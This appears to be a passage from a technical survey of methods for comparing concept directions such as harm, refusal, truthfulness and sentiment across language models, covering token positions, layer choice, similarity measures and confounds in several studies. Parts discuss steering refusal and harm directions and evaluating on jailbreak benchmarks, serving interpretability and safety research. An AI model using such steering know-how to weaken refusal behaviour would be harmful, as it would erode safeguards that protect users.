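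The evidence that activations at the last template token reflect refusal is fairly strong, because the refused benign requests changed sides there even though their text was the same. The evidence that activations at the end of the request reflect harmfulness is weaker, because activations that reflected only a request's source or style could produce the same scores. The refused benign requests came from XSTest, which also supplied part of the benign centre, while AdvBench and JailbreakBench supplied the harmful centre and some of the harmful requests that the models answered. The answered harmful requests also differed between the two positions, because the models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench and the researchers had to draw on SORRY-Bench for the last template token.

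The steering test from Section 1 gives better evidence that the two positions yield different concepts. The researchers computed a harm direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. They then followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a benign request, the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harm direction changed many answers to "Certainly", as if the requests were harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

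However, the researchers added the harm direction only at the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction at every token because it had almost no effect at the earlier tokens alone. The two directions clearly differ, since only the harm direction changed the answers when added at those earlier tokens. The claim that they have opposite effects is less certain, because it depends on where the researchers added each one.

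The position also affects how much a direction depends on topic. In Qwen2, the harm direction from requests about hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harm directions from other risk categories. For refusal directions, the average was 0.89. If every category used the same harmless prompts, we would expect unrelated categories to average about 0.5 (Section 3), so 0.6 suggests that the harm directions share little. Matching the topics of harmful and harmless prompts is therefore especially important when reading the last token of the request.

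### When the last token determines the score

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found a serious problem with using the last token of the request. They gave the same safety training to 75 pretraining runs of a 1-billion-parameter model, covering 25 training datasets with three random seeds each. For each run, they computed a harm direction at that token and used it to score a large set of other prompts.

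The prompt's final token explained 97% to 99% of the variance in these scores in 71 of the 75 runs, and only 3% to 5% in the other four. In most of the models, a score meant to measure harmfulness therefore depended almost entirely on that token. This could happen if the harmful and harmless prompts tended to end differently, for example because only one collection uses full stops. The direction would then include the difference between the final tokens, which is likely to be large at those token positions.

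The confound also made separate runs look alike. For 21 of the 25 datasets, harm scores from runs with different seeds had an average correlation of about 0.99. The other four datasets each included one of the exceptional runs, and their averages were between 0.41 and 0.45. But differences between two models' harm scores were almost unrelated to which model refused a prompt more often, with a correlation of at most 0.14 in either direction.

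Chang and colleagues chose this position because of the result in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, so that result needs the same check. The ending token may matter less in that paper's larger models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The steering test also suggests that the paper's harm direction contains more than punctuation, since there is no obvious reason a direction for full stops would change a model's answer about harm.

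One way to correct for the ending token is to compare prompts only with others that end in the same token. Let $k(x)$ be the token that ends prompt $x$, and let $\bar a_k$ be the average activation of all the prompts, harmful and harmless, that end in token $k$. Centring within each ending token replaces every activation with

$$\tilde a(x)=a(x)-\bar a_{k(x)},$$

after which we take the difference of means as usual. If each set has $n$ prompts, of which $n_{P,k}$ harmful and $n_{N,k}$ harmless ones end in token $k$, the result is

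$$\tilde d=\sum_k \frac{2\,n_{P,k}\,n_{N,k}}{n\,(n_{P,k}+n_{N,k})}\,\big(\bar a_{P,k}-\bar a_{N,k}\big).$$

This is a weighted sum of the harmful-minus-harmless differences within each ending, so differences between endings drop out.

Suppose that harm raises a prompt's score by 1, a final full stop lowers it by 10, and nothing else affects it. Of 100 harmful prompts, 10 end in a full stop and 90 in the word "please". Of 100 harmless prompts, 90 end in a full stop and 10 in "please". The harmful average is 0 and the harmless average is −9. Only 1 point of this 9-point difference comes from harm, and the ending explains 99.7% of the variance in scores. After centring the scores within each ending, the averages are 0.18 and −0.18, and the remaining difference of 0.36 comes entirely from harm. It is smaller than 1 because few prompts in one set share an ending with most of the other set. The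 smaller difference is not a problem in itself, since researchers divide the direction by its length anyway, but it makes sampling noise relatively larger.

Centring discards any ending that appears in only one of the sets, and many requests end in a unique word. It is often easier to give every prompt the same final token, such as a full stop, before running the model. Reading a template token also removes the effect of the token's identity, although attention can still carry information about the end of the request to later positions. Centring makes the ending's share of the variance zero on the prompts used to compute the averages, so researchers should test the correction on new prompts.

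### One token or an average

Researchers often compute truth and sentiment directions from plain text, where they can combine, or pool, several tokens instead of using only the last. Sadeghi and Becker compared the last token with two kinds of pooling, using the best direction from their discriminant family in each case. Max pooling scores every token along the direction computed at the last token and keeps the highest score. Mean pooling averages the tokens' activations, then computes a new direction from the averages.

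| Concept (range over three models) | AUROC at last token | Change with max pooling | Change with mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.957 to 0.969 | −0.051 to −0.101 | −0.007 to −0.016 |
| Sentiment | 0.968 to 0.983 | −0.043 to −0.078 | +0.006 to +0.015 |

Max pooling was worse in every case, but the comparison was unfair to it because a direction computed from the last token was applied to all the others. It might have done better with a direction computed from all the tokens. Mean pooling was significantly worse for truthfulness in two of the three models, and its small gains for sentiment could be due to chance. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because reviewers express it throughout a review. The truth of an answer, by contrast, may not be clear until its last words.

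The last token and the average detect either concept in these texts about equally well, but they may not give the same direction. An average can also pick up length, as it did for Yoruba sentiment in AfroLlama (Section 2). Researchers comparing two models should use the same kind of reading in both, and ideally report results for each kind.

### How the direction changes with depth

Each layer has its own difference of means, and the vectors can differ greatly between layers. Within one model, the cosine between two layers' directions is meaningful because all the layers add to the same residual stream. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured these cosines for 17 concepts in 29 base models. Henry divided each model's layers into regions around the peaks in a concept's separation, then compared the directions at the start and end of a region. The average cosine over 493 combinations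 of concept and model was 0.285, whereas sampling noise alone would have left it at about 0.97.

On average, a region covers a little under half of a model's layers. The average cosine between the last layer of a region and the next layer was 0.828. Being off by one layer therefore matters much less than being off by a third of the model. Even so, a comparison between Llama at one depth and Qwen at another could show low agreement only because the depths differ.

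### Rules for choosing a layer

The simplest rule is to use the same relative depth, fixed in advance, for every model. Sadeghi and Becker chose about 0.44, which is layer 14 of 32 in Llama and Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. They then checked ten depths and found that, from 3/8 upwards, the AUROC for each concept and model varied by at most 0.04. In every model, the AUROC averaged over concepts at their chosen layer was within 0.004 of the best layer's.

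This rule assumes that two models do similar processing at the same fraction of their depth. If this is wrong, the comparison will usually understate their agreement, which is the safer error when claiming that a concept is shared.

Steering depends on the layer much more than detection does. In Llama, the truthfulness direction had an effect of 0.455 at layer 10, 0.333 at layer 14 and 0.065 at layer 20. The effect for sentiment, which Sadeghi and Becker measured on a different scale, rose from 0.300 to 0.849 to 1.097 at the same layers. These figures are only roughly comparable across layers because each layer had its own limit on side effects. Still, a layer that works well for steering one concept may work badly for another.

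Another common rule is to choose the layer with the best separation on held-out prompts. Each model's layer then depends on that model alone, so the rule does not build agreement into the comparison. However, the scores can be so close that the choice of layer is down to chance. For truthfulness in Qwen, the AUROC was 0.961 at layer 14, 0.966 at layer 16 and 0.965 at layer 18, with a margin of error of about 0.007. The rule also favours layers where a confound separates the prompts well. The final results should come from prompts not used to choose the layer.

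Arditi and colleagues instead chose the token position and layer by the direction's causal effect on refusal (Section 1), after excluding roughly the last fifth of the layers and any candidates that disturbed the model's other outputs. This rule ties the choice to the model's behaviour, but it can select different positions in almost identical models.

Chang and colleagues applied a version of the rule to twelve models with the same architecture, pretraining data and safety training, which differed only in their random seeds. Each model had 112 candidates, one for each combination of 16 layers and seven template tokens. No candidate met the criteria in all twelve models, and five models had no suitable candidate until the researchers dropped one criterion. The chosen tokens ranged from the first of the seven to the last. Even four models built on the same pretraining run used three different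 tokens between them.

Reading each model at its own layer and token also made related models look less alike. Chang and colleagues found that refusal scores correlated more closely between models from the same pretraining run than between models from different runs. The difference in correlation was 0.401 when every model used the same layer and token, but only 0.101 when each used its own.

Henry proposed waiting until the direction stops changing and taking it from the first layer after a region ends. In an intervention test, this layer did better than the one with peak separation in 341 of 493 cases (69%). But against other layers at a matched depth, it did better in only 263 cases (53%), no better than chance. The advantage therefore came from using a later layer rather than from the direction's stability. Stability also can't be checked for the 45% of regions that end at the model's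 last layer, because there is no next layer to compare.

### Choosing layers by agreement

For each of five models, Kim and Han considered relative depths from 1/8 to 7/8. Using their anchor prompts, they chose the depth that gave the highest cosine between families for directions representing the same behaviour. This was 3/8 in Llama, 4/8 in Mistral and Phi, 5/8 in Gemma and 6/8 in Qwen. They then reported the same kind of cosine, which averaged 0.79 among four of the families, as evidence that the directions are similar across models. This is circular, because they had already chosen the layers to make that similarity as high as possible.

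For example, suppose two models have unrelated directions, and their cosine at any pair of layers, one from each model, varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the cosines are independent and normally distributed, the highest one will be, on average, as follows.

| Layers available | Pairs to choose from | Expected highest cosine |
|---|---|---|
| One in each model | 1 | 0 |
| Seven in one model, one in the other | 7 | 0.27 |
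| Seven in each model | 49 | 0.45 |

A researcher who reported only the highest value could therefore find a cosine of 0.45 between unrelated directions. The real increase would be smaller because neighbouring layers give similar results.

Kim and Han also limited the problem by using one layer per model for all ten behaviours. If the ten cosines vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 0.063, and the highest of 49 such averages would be about 0.14, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain an average of 0.79. Gemma also remained far from the other families, although they chose its layer by the same procedure.

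Confounds are a bigger worry than chance. A rule that maximises agreement will select a depth where the models share a confound over one where the concept dominates but the models differ. Applied to token positions, the same rule would tend to select the last token of the request in most of Chang and colleagues' models. Harm scores at that position agreed at 0.99 because of the ending token.

Kim and Han partly address this. They recomputed the directions at the same relative depth in all five models, then tested how well classifiers trained on four models worked on the fifth. They did this for seven depths.

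| Relative depth | Accuracy in choosing among ten behaviours | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.550 | 0.830 |
| 2/8 | 0.653 | 0.876 |
| 3/8 | 0.650 | 0.876 |
| 4/8 | 0.678 | 0.900 |
| 5/8 | 0.744 | 0.907 |
| 6/8 | 0.724 | 0.902 |
| 7/8 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| Layers chosen for agreement | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Directions taken at a common depth of 5/8 classified at least as well as those from the layers chosen for agreement, so the classification results do not depend on that circular choice. But directions can classify well without matching closely. Kim and Han also plotted the cosine against depth for each family and described it as stable over a broad range of middle layers. This is more relevant to whether the directions match, although the clearest test would be the average cosine with all the models at one fixed depth.

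Researchers who choose layers by agreement can reduce the circularity by choosing them on one group of concepts and reporting the cosines for another. They can also get a baseline by applying the same selection procedure to mismatched concepts, such as refusal in Llama and arithmetic in Qwen. If the best cosine for mismatched concepts is 0.4, the cosines for matched concepts should be compared with that value.

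### Fixing the choice or showing the grid

The best protection is to fix the token position and relative depth before computing any similarity between models. Researchers should report the chat template, the role of the position and the actual token there for each model, along with how they numbered the layers. The same layer number could refer to different activations in two studies. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, count from 0, and Kim and Han stored one more set of activations than the model has layers, presumably to include the input to the first layer.

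If researchers comparing two models have no good reason to prefer one token position or depth, they should report the similarity for every pair of depths at each position. High values across a broad range of similar depths are more convincing than a single peak, which could be due to chance. A confound could still produce this pattern, so reporting every value does not replace better prompts.

A grid from one set of models can also be used to choose a layer and token before testing other models. Chang and colleagues did this with refusal scores. At every layer and template token in their first twelve models, they correlated the difference between two models' scores with the difference in how often those models refused each prompt. Based on the results, they chose layer 13 of 16 at the last template token, which the causal rule could not have chosen because it excludes late layers. They preregistered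 this choice and tested it on models trained on 24 other datasets. The correlation was 0.575, compared with 0.306 at the layer and token they had fixed originally. They could not test layer 13 in their 150-million-parameter models, which have only 12 layers, so a prediction for models of different sizes should specify a relative depth.

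## Comparing directions between models of different dimension

Directions from models of different dimension have different numbers of coordinates, so they can't be compared directly. Researchers can instead compare the directions' scores for the same prompts, their cosines with the same reference texts, or the relations among directions for the same concepts. They can also fit a map from one model's space to the other's. All four methods give a number that looks like an ordinary correlation or cosine, but it can be high for reasons other than a shared concept.

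### Correlating scores on held-out prompts

The simplest method runs new prompts through both models and takes the dot product of each activation with that model's own direction, which Sadeghi and Becker call the probe score. The similarity is the correlation between the two lists of scores:

$$r=\mathrm{corr}_x\big(d_A\cdot a_A(x),\; d_B\cdot a_B(x)\big).$$

The models' widths don't matter, because each prompt gets one number per model. Rotating a model's coordinates or rescaling its activations doesn't change the result either.

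If the new prompts include both positive and negative examples, the labels alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose each direction separates the classes by 3 standard deviations, but the two models' scores are unrelated within each class. The correlation over all prompts is still $3^2/(3^2+4)=0.69$. Correlating the scores within each class removes this effect, but not confounds that vary within a class. In the models that Chang and colleagues trained, harm scores correlated at 0.99 because they depended on the prompt's final token.

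Scores can also correlate when the directions have little in common. For example, the directions (0.2, 0.98, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.98) in the same model have a cosine of 0.04. If activations have variance 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the others, the first coordinate contributes 4 to the variance of each score and the rest contributes 0.96, so the scores correlate at 4/4.96 = 0.81. The method also ignores any part of a direction along which activations on the new prompts don't vary.

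### Cosines with anchor prompts

Anchor prompts are a fixed set of texts that every model reads. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) introduced the idea of describing a vector by its cosines with such a set. Kim and Han apply it to concept directions. They subtract the average anchor activation $\mu$ from each anchor's activation, then record the direction's cosine with each of the results:

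$$p_i(d)=\cos\big(d,\;a(z_i)-\mu\big),\qquad \text{similarity}=\cos\big(p^A(d_A),\,p^B(d_B)\big).$$

With 300 anchors, each direction becomes a profile of 300 numbers in every model. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains that this helps because a cosine depends only on the angle between two vectors, so rotating the coordinate system doesn't change it.

Suppose model A has three dimensions and the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), and model B has two dimensions and the direction (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, we leave out the centring step at first.

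| Anchor | Activation in A | Activation in B | Cosine with A's direction | Cosine with B's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.6, −0.8) | 0 | −1 |

The profiles are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, −1). Their dot product is 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 and their lengths are 1 and 1.41, so their cosine is 0.68.

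The cosine of 0.68 depends heavily on the anchors. It would be 0.96 without the third anchor, 0.55 if the third text were included twice, and 0.82 if the first were included five times. Centring the anchors as Kim and Han do raises it to 0.94. The effect is unusually large here because there are only three anchors, but two studies that handle the mean differently could still report quite different similarities for the same directions.

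Comparing anchor profiles is almost the same as correlating two directions' scores on the anchors, because an anchor's cosine with a direction is its score on that direction divided by the lengths of the two vectors. The anchor method therefore has the same weakness as correlating scores on held-out prompts when activations vary much more along some axes than others. The main difference is that anchors can cover many subjects, while held-out prompts usually resemble the contrast prompts.

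In *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) tested the original method, with random anchors and plain cosines, on four small language models. They gave each test sentence a profile in one model and looked for the most similar profile in another. The best match was the same sentence less than 2% of the time for 11 of the 12 ordered pairs of models, and 10% of the time for the remaining pair. They attribute the poor matching to redundant anchors, shifts in the mean, and uneven stretching of the space. Centring corrects only the shifts in the mean.

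Their remedy replaces the random anchors with weighted averages of many texts, and replaces the cosine with a product that corrects for the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations:

$$s(x,z)=(a(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a(z)-\mu).$$

For a concept direction, $d$ would replace $a(x)-\mu$. Invertible linear changes to the space, including uneven stretching, do not affect the exact form of this product. With both changes, the success rate rose to between 82% and 96%. However, 300 anchors are far too few to estimate the covariance of a space with 4,096 dimensions, so the correction needs many more texts. The test was also harder than comparing concept directions, because it required identifying one sentence among many from the same templates.

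### Representational similarity analysis

Researchers with directions for many concepts can compare the relations among them. They compute the cosine between every pair of concepts in model A, do the same in model B, and correlate the two tables:

$$C_A[j,k]=\cos\big(d^A_j,\,d^A_k\big),\qquad \mathrm{RSA}=\mathrm{corr}_{j<k}\big(C_A[j,k],\;C_B[j,k]\big).$$

Correlating a single row of each table shows how well one concept's relations match.

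Neuroscientists developed the method to compare brain recordings, usually with individual stimuli instead of concepts. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that the result depends only on the distances between the items. Two models could therefore have identical tables even if their concept directions were related to the rest of their activations in completely different ways. The method also needs many concepts, because ten concepts give only 45 cosines per model, and these are not independent.

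A few strong features can dominate the tables. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small networks trained on known pairs of tasks. Ideally, networks trained on the same tasks would have scored as the most similar, but the scores departed substantially from that pattern because some features take up much more of a network's variance than others, even when the network needs both.

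Using the same inputs in both models can also raise the similarity scores. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that two image networks with random weights can look very similar because inputs that resemble each other produce activations that resemble each other in both. After a correction for similarity among the inputs, the random networks were much less alike than a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. Concept directions have the same problem, because two concepts whose texts share a lot of vocabulary will probably have directions close to each other in any model.

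### Fitting a map and taking a cosine

The fourth method learns how to translate between the spaces. Researchers run ordinary text through both models and fit a matrix $M$ and an offset $b$ that predict B's activations from A's. They then carry A's direction across and take an ordinary cosine:

$$a_B(x)\approx M\,a_A(x)+b,\qquad \text{similarity}=\cos\big(M d_A,\,d_B\big).$$

The offset has no effect on $d_A$ because it cancels when one average is subtracted from another. The map from B to A is fitted separately, so it can give a different similarity. Both similarities are worth reporting.

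An unrestricted map can stretch some directions and shrink others. An orthogonal Procrustes map is the rotation that brings one model's activations as close as possible to the other's. It preserves lengths and angles, except when it maps into a narrower space and has to discard some dimensions. A high cosine after a rotation is therefore stronger evidence of similar geometry than the same cosine after an unrestricted map.

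The choice of text for fitting the map is critical. Suppose we fit an unrestricted map on the contrast prompts themselves. With fewer prompts than dimensions, it can usually reproduce every activation in B exactly, and then

$$M d_A=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\big(Ma_A(x)+b\big)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\big(Ma_A(x)+b\big)=d_B.$$

The cosine is exactly 1, and it would be 1 even if we had assigned the labels at random. To avoid this, Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 pieces of neutral text. But these maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new neutral text and only 13% to 47% on the truth and sentiment texts. A low cosine could therefore mean that the map fails on those texts, not that the models represent the concept differently.

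A good linear fit does not guarantee that the other methods will also find the models similar. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that two networks can be very similar under a linear map without having a high RSA score. It cites a comparison of many models in which the two measures correlated at only 0.73.

### Finding the zero point

Because of these biases, unrelated models don't necessarily score zero. Gröger and colleagues estimate the real baseline by shuffling. They randomly reorder the items in one model, so that they no longer correspond to the items in the other, and recompute the similarity many times. They then choose a threshold $\tau$ that few shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score $s$ so that the threshold becomes zero. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the rescaled score is

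$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right).$$

For instance, if the measured similarity were 0.79 and the threshold 0.30, the calibrated score would be 0.70. One can shuffle the prompts, the anchors or the concepts, depending on the method.

Shuffling tests whether the models are related at all, but a shared confound would also produce a positive result. A second baseline is the similarity between mismatched concepts, such as refusal in Llama and sentiment in Qwen. If this similarity is nearly as high as that between matched concepts, the agreement is not specific to the concept.

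### The anchor study: five families and ten concepts

Kim and Han used chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B. They computed each direction from activations at the last token of the chat template, using 100 positive and 100 negative prompts. They chose each model's layer to maximise agreement between families. The average cosine between profiles for the same concept was 0.79 among the first four families, but only 0.19 between Gemma and the others.

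The following table averages their figures for individual pairs of models.

| Concept | Positive prompts | Negative prompts | Cosine among the four families | Cosine with Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | GSM8K word problems | exam questions on other subjects | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | harmful requests | benign requests, same collection | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Toxicity | toxic online comments | news articles | 0.90 | 0.23 |
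| Emotion | angry messages | joyful messages | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Sycophancy | sycophantic examples | non-sycophantic examples | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Factual | MMLU exam questions | opinion survey questions | 0.83 | −0.12 |
| Sentiment | positive film reviews | negative film reviews | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Race bias | biased BBQ examples | unbiased BBQ examples | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Gender bias | biased BBQ examples | unbiased BBQ examples | 0.65 | 0.31 |
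| Science | GPQA science questions | exam questions outside science | 0.57 | −0.08 |

Several of the contrasts don't isolate the concepts they are named after. The "math" contrast compares school word problems with exam questions on other subjects, so it also includes differences in length, format and difficulty. The "toxicity" contrast compares rude comments with news reports. A model with no representation of toxicity would still distinguish an informal comment from a journalist's summary, and the directions from two such models might well agree at 0.90. Comparing toxic comments with civil ones from the same website would be a much better test. The "refusal" contrast is a harm contrast, because its labels describe the requests and not the models' replies.

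Four of the ten concepts (math, toxicity, factual and science) take their positive and negative prompts from different sources. Their average cosine among the four model families is 0.81, compared with 0.78 for the other six. If differences between sources explained most of the agreement, this gap should be much larger. The small gap is mild evidence against that explanation, but the six same-source contrasts can have confounds of their own, and ten concepts are too few for a precise comparison.

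The negative values do not justify Kim and Han's interpretation that Gemma's factual and science directions point the opposite way from the other families'. The other four families agree with each other, so a single poorly estimated Gemma direction would have a similar cosine with all of them. Four slightly negative values for one concept are therefore little more evidence than one such value.

The anchors are a further weakness. Kim and Han took 20 anchor prompts from each of 15 benchmarks. Among these benchmarks, GSM8K, MMLU and Civil Comments also supplied the positive prompts for "math", "factual" and "toxicity". No prompt is used both as an anchor and as a positive prompt, but prompts from the same benchmark share a style. The "math" direction will therefore be close to the GSM8K anchors in every model, and probably also to the 20 anchors from MATH, which also contains maths problems.

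A small group of anchors like this can produce a high cosine between the profiles by itself. Suppose the maths direction has a cosine of 0.4 with each of the 40 maths anchors in both models. Its cosines with the other 260 anchors are random, typically about 0.05 in size, and unrelated between the models. The maths anchors then contribute $40\times0.4^2=6.4$ to the squared length of each profile, and the others contribute $260\times0.05^2=0.65$. The cosine between the profiles is about $6.4/7.05=0.91$, even though the only similarity is that the maths direction aligns with maths problems in both models.

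Safety benchmarks supply another 80 of the 300 anchors, which could do the same for refusal. Kim and Han varied the number of anchors from 75 to 600, and the classification AUROC in Mistral stayed between 0.952 and 0.959. But every version used the same 15 benchmarks, so this doesn't address the overlap. Removing the benchmarks that match a concept and recomputing its cosine would be an easy way to check.

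They also report no average cosine for mismatched concepts, but in their two-dimensional plot, directions from the four families cluster by concept, with refusal near toxicity and math near science. So the agreement is at least partly specific to each contrast, whatever the contrast measures.

### Steering with the carried direction

Kim and Han then tested whether a profile from other models could produce a working direction in Mistral. They averaged the profiles from Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma to get 300 numbers $c_i$, then used these as weights on Mistral's own centred and normalised anchor activations $\hat a(z_i)$:

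$$v=\sum_{i=1}^{300} c_i\,\hat a(z_i).$$

This method needs no labelled prompts in Mistral. They added the vector to Mistral's activations at strengths from −5 to +5 and compared its effects with those of the direction from Mistral's own contrast prompts and one random vector. The table shows how much each measure changed between −5 and +5.

| Measure in Mistral | Direction from other models | Mistral's own direction | Random vector |
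|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, WildJailbreak | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Safe replies, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
| Safe replies, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Anger minus joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |
| Gender bias | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Race bias | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Maths accuracy | −0.01 | +0.03 | −0.01 |

The carried direction had 71% to 98% of the effect of Mistral's own direction on the three safety measures, and a little under half on sentiment and emotion. These effects are too large to be a product of the similarity measure, so the anchors carry some usable information between models.

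However, Kim and Han's "refusal rate" does not measure refusal alone. It is the share of replies that a classifier, LlamaGuard 3, judged safe, so a harmless answer counted the same as a refusal. A direction for harmful topics could also make the model more cautious, since adding a harm direction can make a model refuse (Section 1). On JailbreakBench, the random vector raised the share of safe replies too, from 0.33 without steering to 0.47 at +5 and 0.40 at −5. The difference between +5 and −5 is only 0.07, which understates this effect. From the unsteered model to +5, the share rose by 0.32 with the carried direction, 0.21 with Mistral's own and 0.14 with the random vector.

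The bias and math directions had no consistent effect, even when they came from Mistral's own prompts. At both extremes, the math direction cut accuracy from 0.64 to below 0.10. We would expect this if the direction represents the style of word problems, but it is also possible that no single direction can improve a model's arithmetic. The high agreement on "math" (0.94) did not predict a useful effect on accuracy.

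### Feature Stories: the geometry of 1,036 concepts

Scherbakov and colleagues applied representational similarity analysis to their story vectors, using a dataset they call Feature Stories. Within each of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it, they computed the cosine between every pair of 1,036 concept vectors. They then compared the 536,130 cosines per model across models at matched relative depths.

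Each concept's cosines with the other 1,035 concepts were also correlated between models. The median rank correlation, averaged over the three pairs of models, was 0.987, and 90% of the concepts had a correlation of at least 0.967. Gemma was not an outlier. Procedural concepts such as "exact closed-form solution" (0.868) were among the least reproducible, while "active listening" and "setting boundaries" exceeded 0.994.

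A handful of broad patterns account for most of the 0.987 correlation, so it does not imply near-perfect agreement about each of the thousand concepts. The researchers broke the concept vectors down into modes, which are perpendicular axes ordered by how much of the vectors' total squared length they account for. The largest is the valence axis described in Section 4, and its share is similar in all three models. The next five are order and boundaries, authenticity, self-expansion, epistemic humility, and traditionalism. The same six modes appeared in all three models, and concepts' positions along them correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 between models.

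We estimate that if two models shared only these six modes, their similarity tables would still correlate at about 0.9. The mean squared cosine among the concepts equals the sum of the squares of each mode's share of the total squared length. In Qwen, this sum is about 0.097, based on the researchers' estimate of 10.3 effective modes. The first mode has 23.8% of the total squared length, the first four have 50% and the first six have 64%, so the six contribute at least 0.089 to the sum.

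The measured agreement of 0.987 is higher than 0.9, so the models probably share some finer structure too, but 0.987 is much less impressive against a baseline of 0.9 than against a baseline of 0. One could measure the finer agreement directly by removing the six modes from every vector and correlating the tables again. The finer agreement matters for claims about a specific concept such as reward hacking, because that concept's relations to others could match between models largely because it lies at the negative end of valence in each.

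All three models also received the same stories, so similarity among the texts could explain part of the agreement, as it did for the random image networks. The stories for compassion and for warmth probably share many words, which would make their vectors similar in any model. A later section compares model directions with baselines that use only words.

Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that for broad questions about which concepts are near each other, checking one of these models is enough. That is reasonable for these three models and these stories, but it would be risky to extend it to what the vectors do, because concepts can have the same neighbours in two models while their vectors promote mostly different words. They used each model's output layer to list the 20 words that each vector most promotes. For the same concept in two models, the shared words made up only 2.8% of all the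 words on the two lists, compared with 0.1% for different concepts. Different vocabularies explain some of this, but the overlap was still only 5.5% when they compared just the stems of English words. The amount of overlap was also unrelated to how well a concept's profile matched (a correlation of −0.06).

### Why Gemma is an outlier in only one study

Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it. The two models' directions had an average cosine of 0.17 in the anchor study, but their concept geometry matched closely in Feature Stories. The disagreement must therefore come from how the researchers obtained or compared the directions, and the studies differ in at least five ways.

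| Possible cause | Anchor study | Feature Stories | Has a source tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison method | cosines with 300 anchor texts | cosines among 1,036 concept vectors | no |
| Pooling | last token of the chat template | average over story tokens after the first 50 | no |
| Activation scale | dominant axes can distort the anchors as well as the directions | no anchors, and much that the paired stories share cancels out | no |
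| Prompts | 100 per side, often from unlike sources | 1,000 matched stories per side | no |
| Layer | 3/8 of the depth in Llama, 5/8 in Gemma | same relative depth in every model | partly |

The comparison method and activation scale may interact. Activations varied far more in Sadeghi and Becker's Gemma model than in their Llama model (Section 1). A uniform difference in scale would not affect a cosine, but the extra variance would matter if most of it lay along a few axes. The anchor profiles would then mostly reflect those axes, and so would a mean difference from only 100 prompts. Sadeghi and Becker did find that directions corrected for uneven variance detect concepts better than the mean difference in all three of their models, including Gemma (Section 2). However, they used Gemma-3-12B, and nobody has tested whether the same explanation applies to Gemma-2-9B in the anchor study.

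Kim and Han's classification results fit this explanation. They trained a classifier on profiles from the other four families to predict which of the ten concepts a prompt came from. On Gemma, it correctly classified 87% of the refusal prompts and 56% of the science prompts, but at most 7% of the prompts for any other concept. Separate classifiers for each concept still separated Gemma's positive and negative prompts, with AUROCs of 0.97 for math and 0.93 for toxicity. We would expect this if something had shifted all of Gemma's profiles in the same way but left the differences between prompts partly intact.

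The retrieval test by Svendsen and colleagues is evidence that the problem isn't limited to Gemma. Plain anchor cosines failed just as badly between TinyLlama and GPT-2, and the only pair that reached 10% was from TinyLlama to a small Gemma 3 model. Uneven activations are evidently a problem in other families too, so an explanation based on them would also have to account for why Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi agreed so well in the anchor study.

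Kim and Han's data provide partial evidence about only one of the differences, layer choice. When they added the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and read it at half depth, it also separated from the other families. In their classification test at matched depths (Section 5), results varied widely between families at all seven depths. This suggests that no shared depth made Gemma fully match the other families, although the averages don't show which family did worst.

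Gemma 2 may also be unusual. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) compared token embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to each token before the first layer. They computed the pairwise cosines among the same 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated these cosines between models. The cosines mostly agreed within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but not among Gemma 2 models of different sizes. Lee and colleagues left the reason for future work. If Gemma 2 models differ from each other at the input, some of that difference could persist into later layers and affect the anchors. But the close match in Feature Stories shows that relations among concepts can still be similar in the middle layers.

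Two studies that used maps also found more agreement than the anchor study did. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reports that a rotation can carry steering vectors from a Gemma model to Llama with only a modest loss, and Sadeghi and Becker found that detection directions transferred well to and from Gemma 3. On balance, the low anchor cosines more likely come from the measurement than from Gemma lacking the concepts. Applying each method to the other study's vectors would test this. Kim and Han's ten directions per model are enough for a small representational similarity analysis, and the Feature Stories vectors could go through the 300 anchors. If Gemma matched the other models only in the first test, the anchors would be responsible for the low cosines. If it matched them only in the second, the cause would be the prompts, the token position or the layer.

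## Testing whether matched directions do the same work in each model

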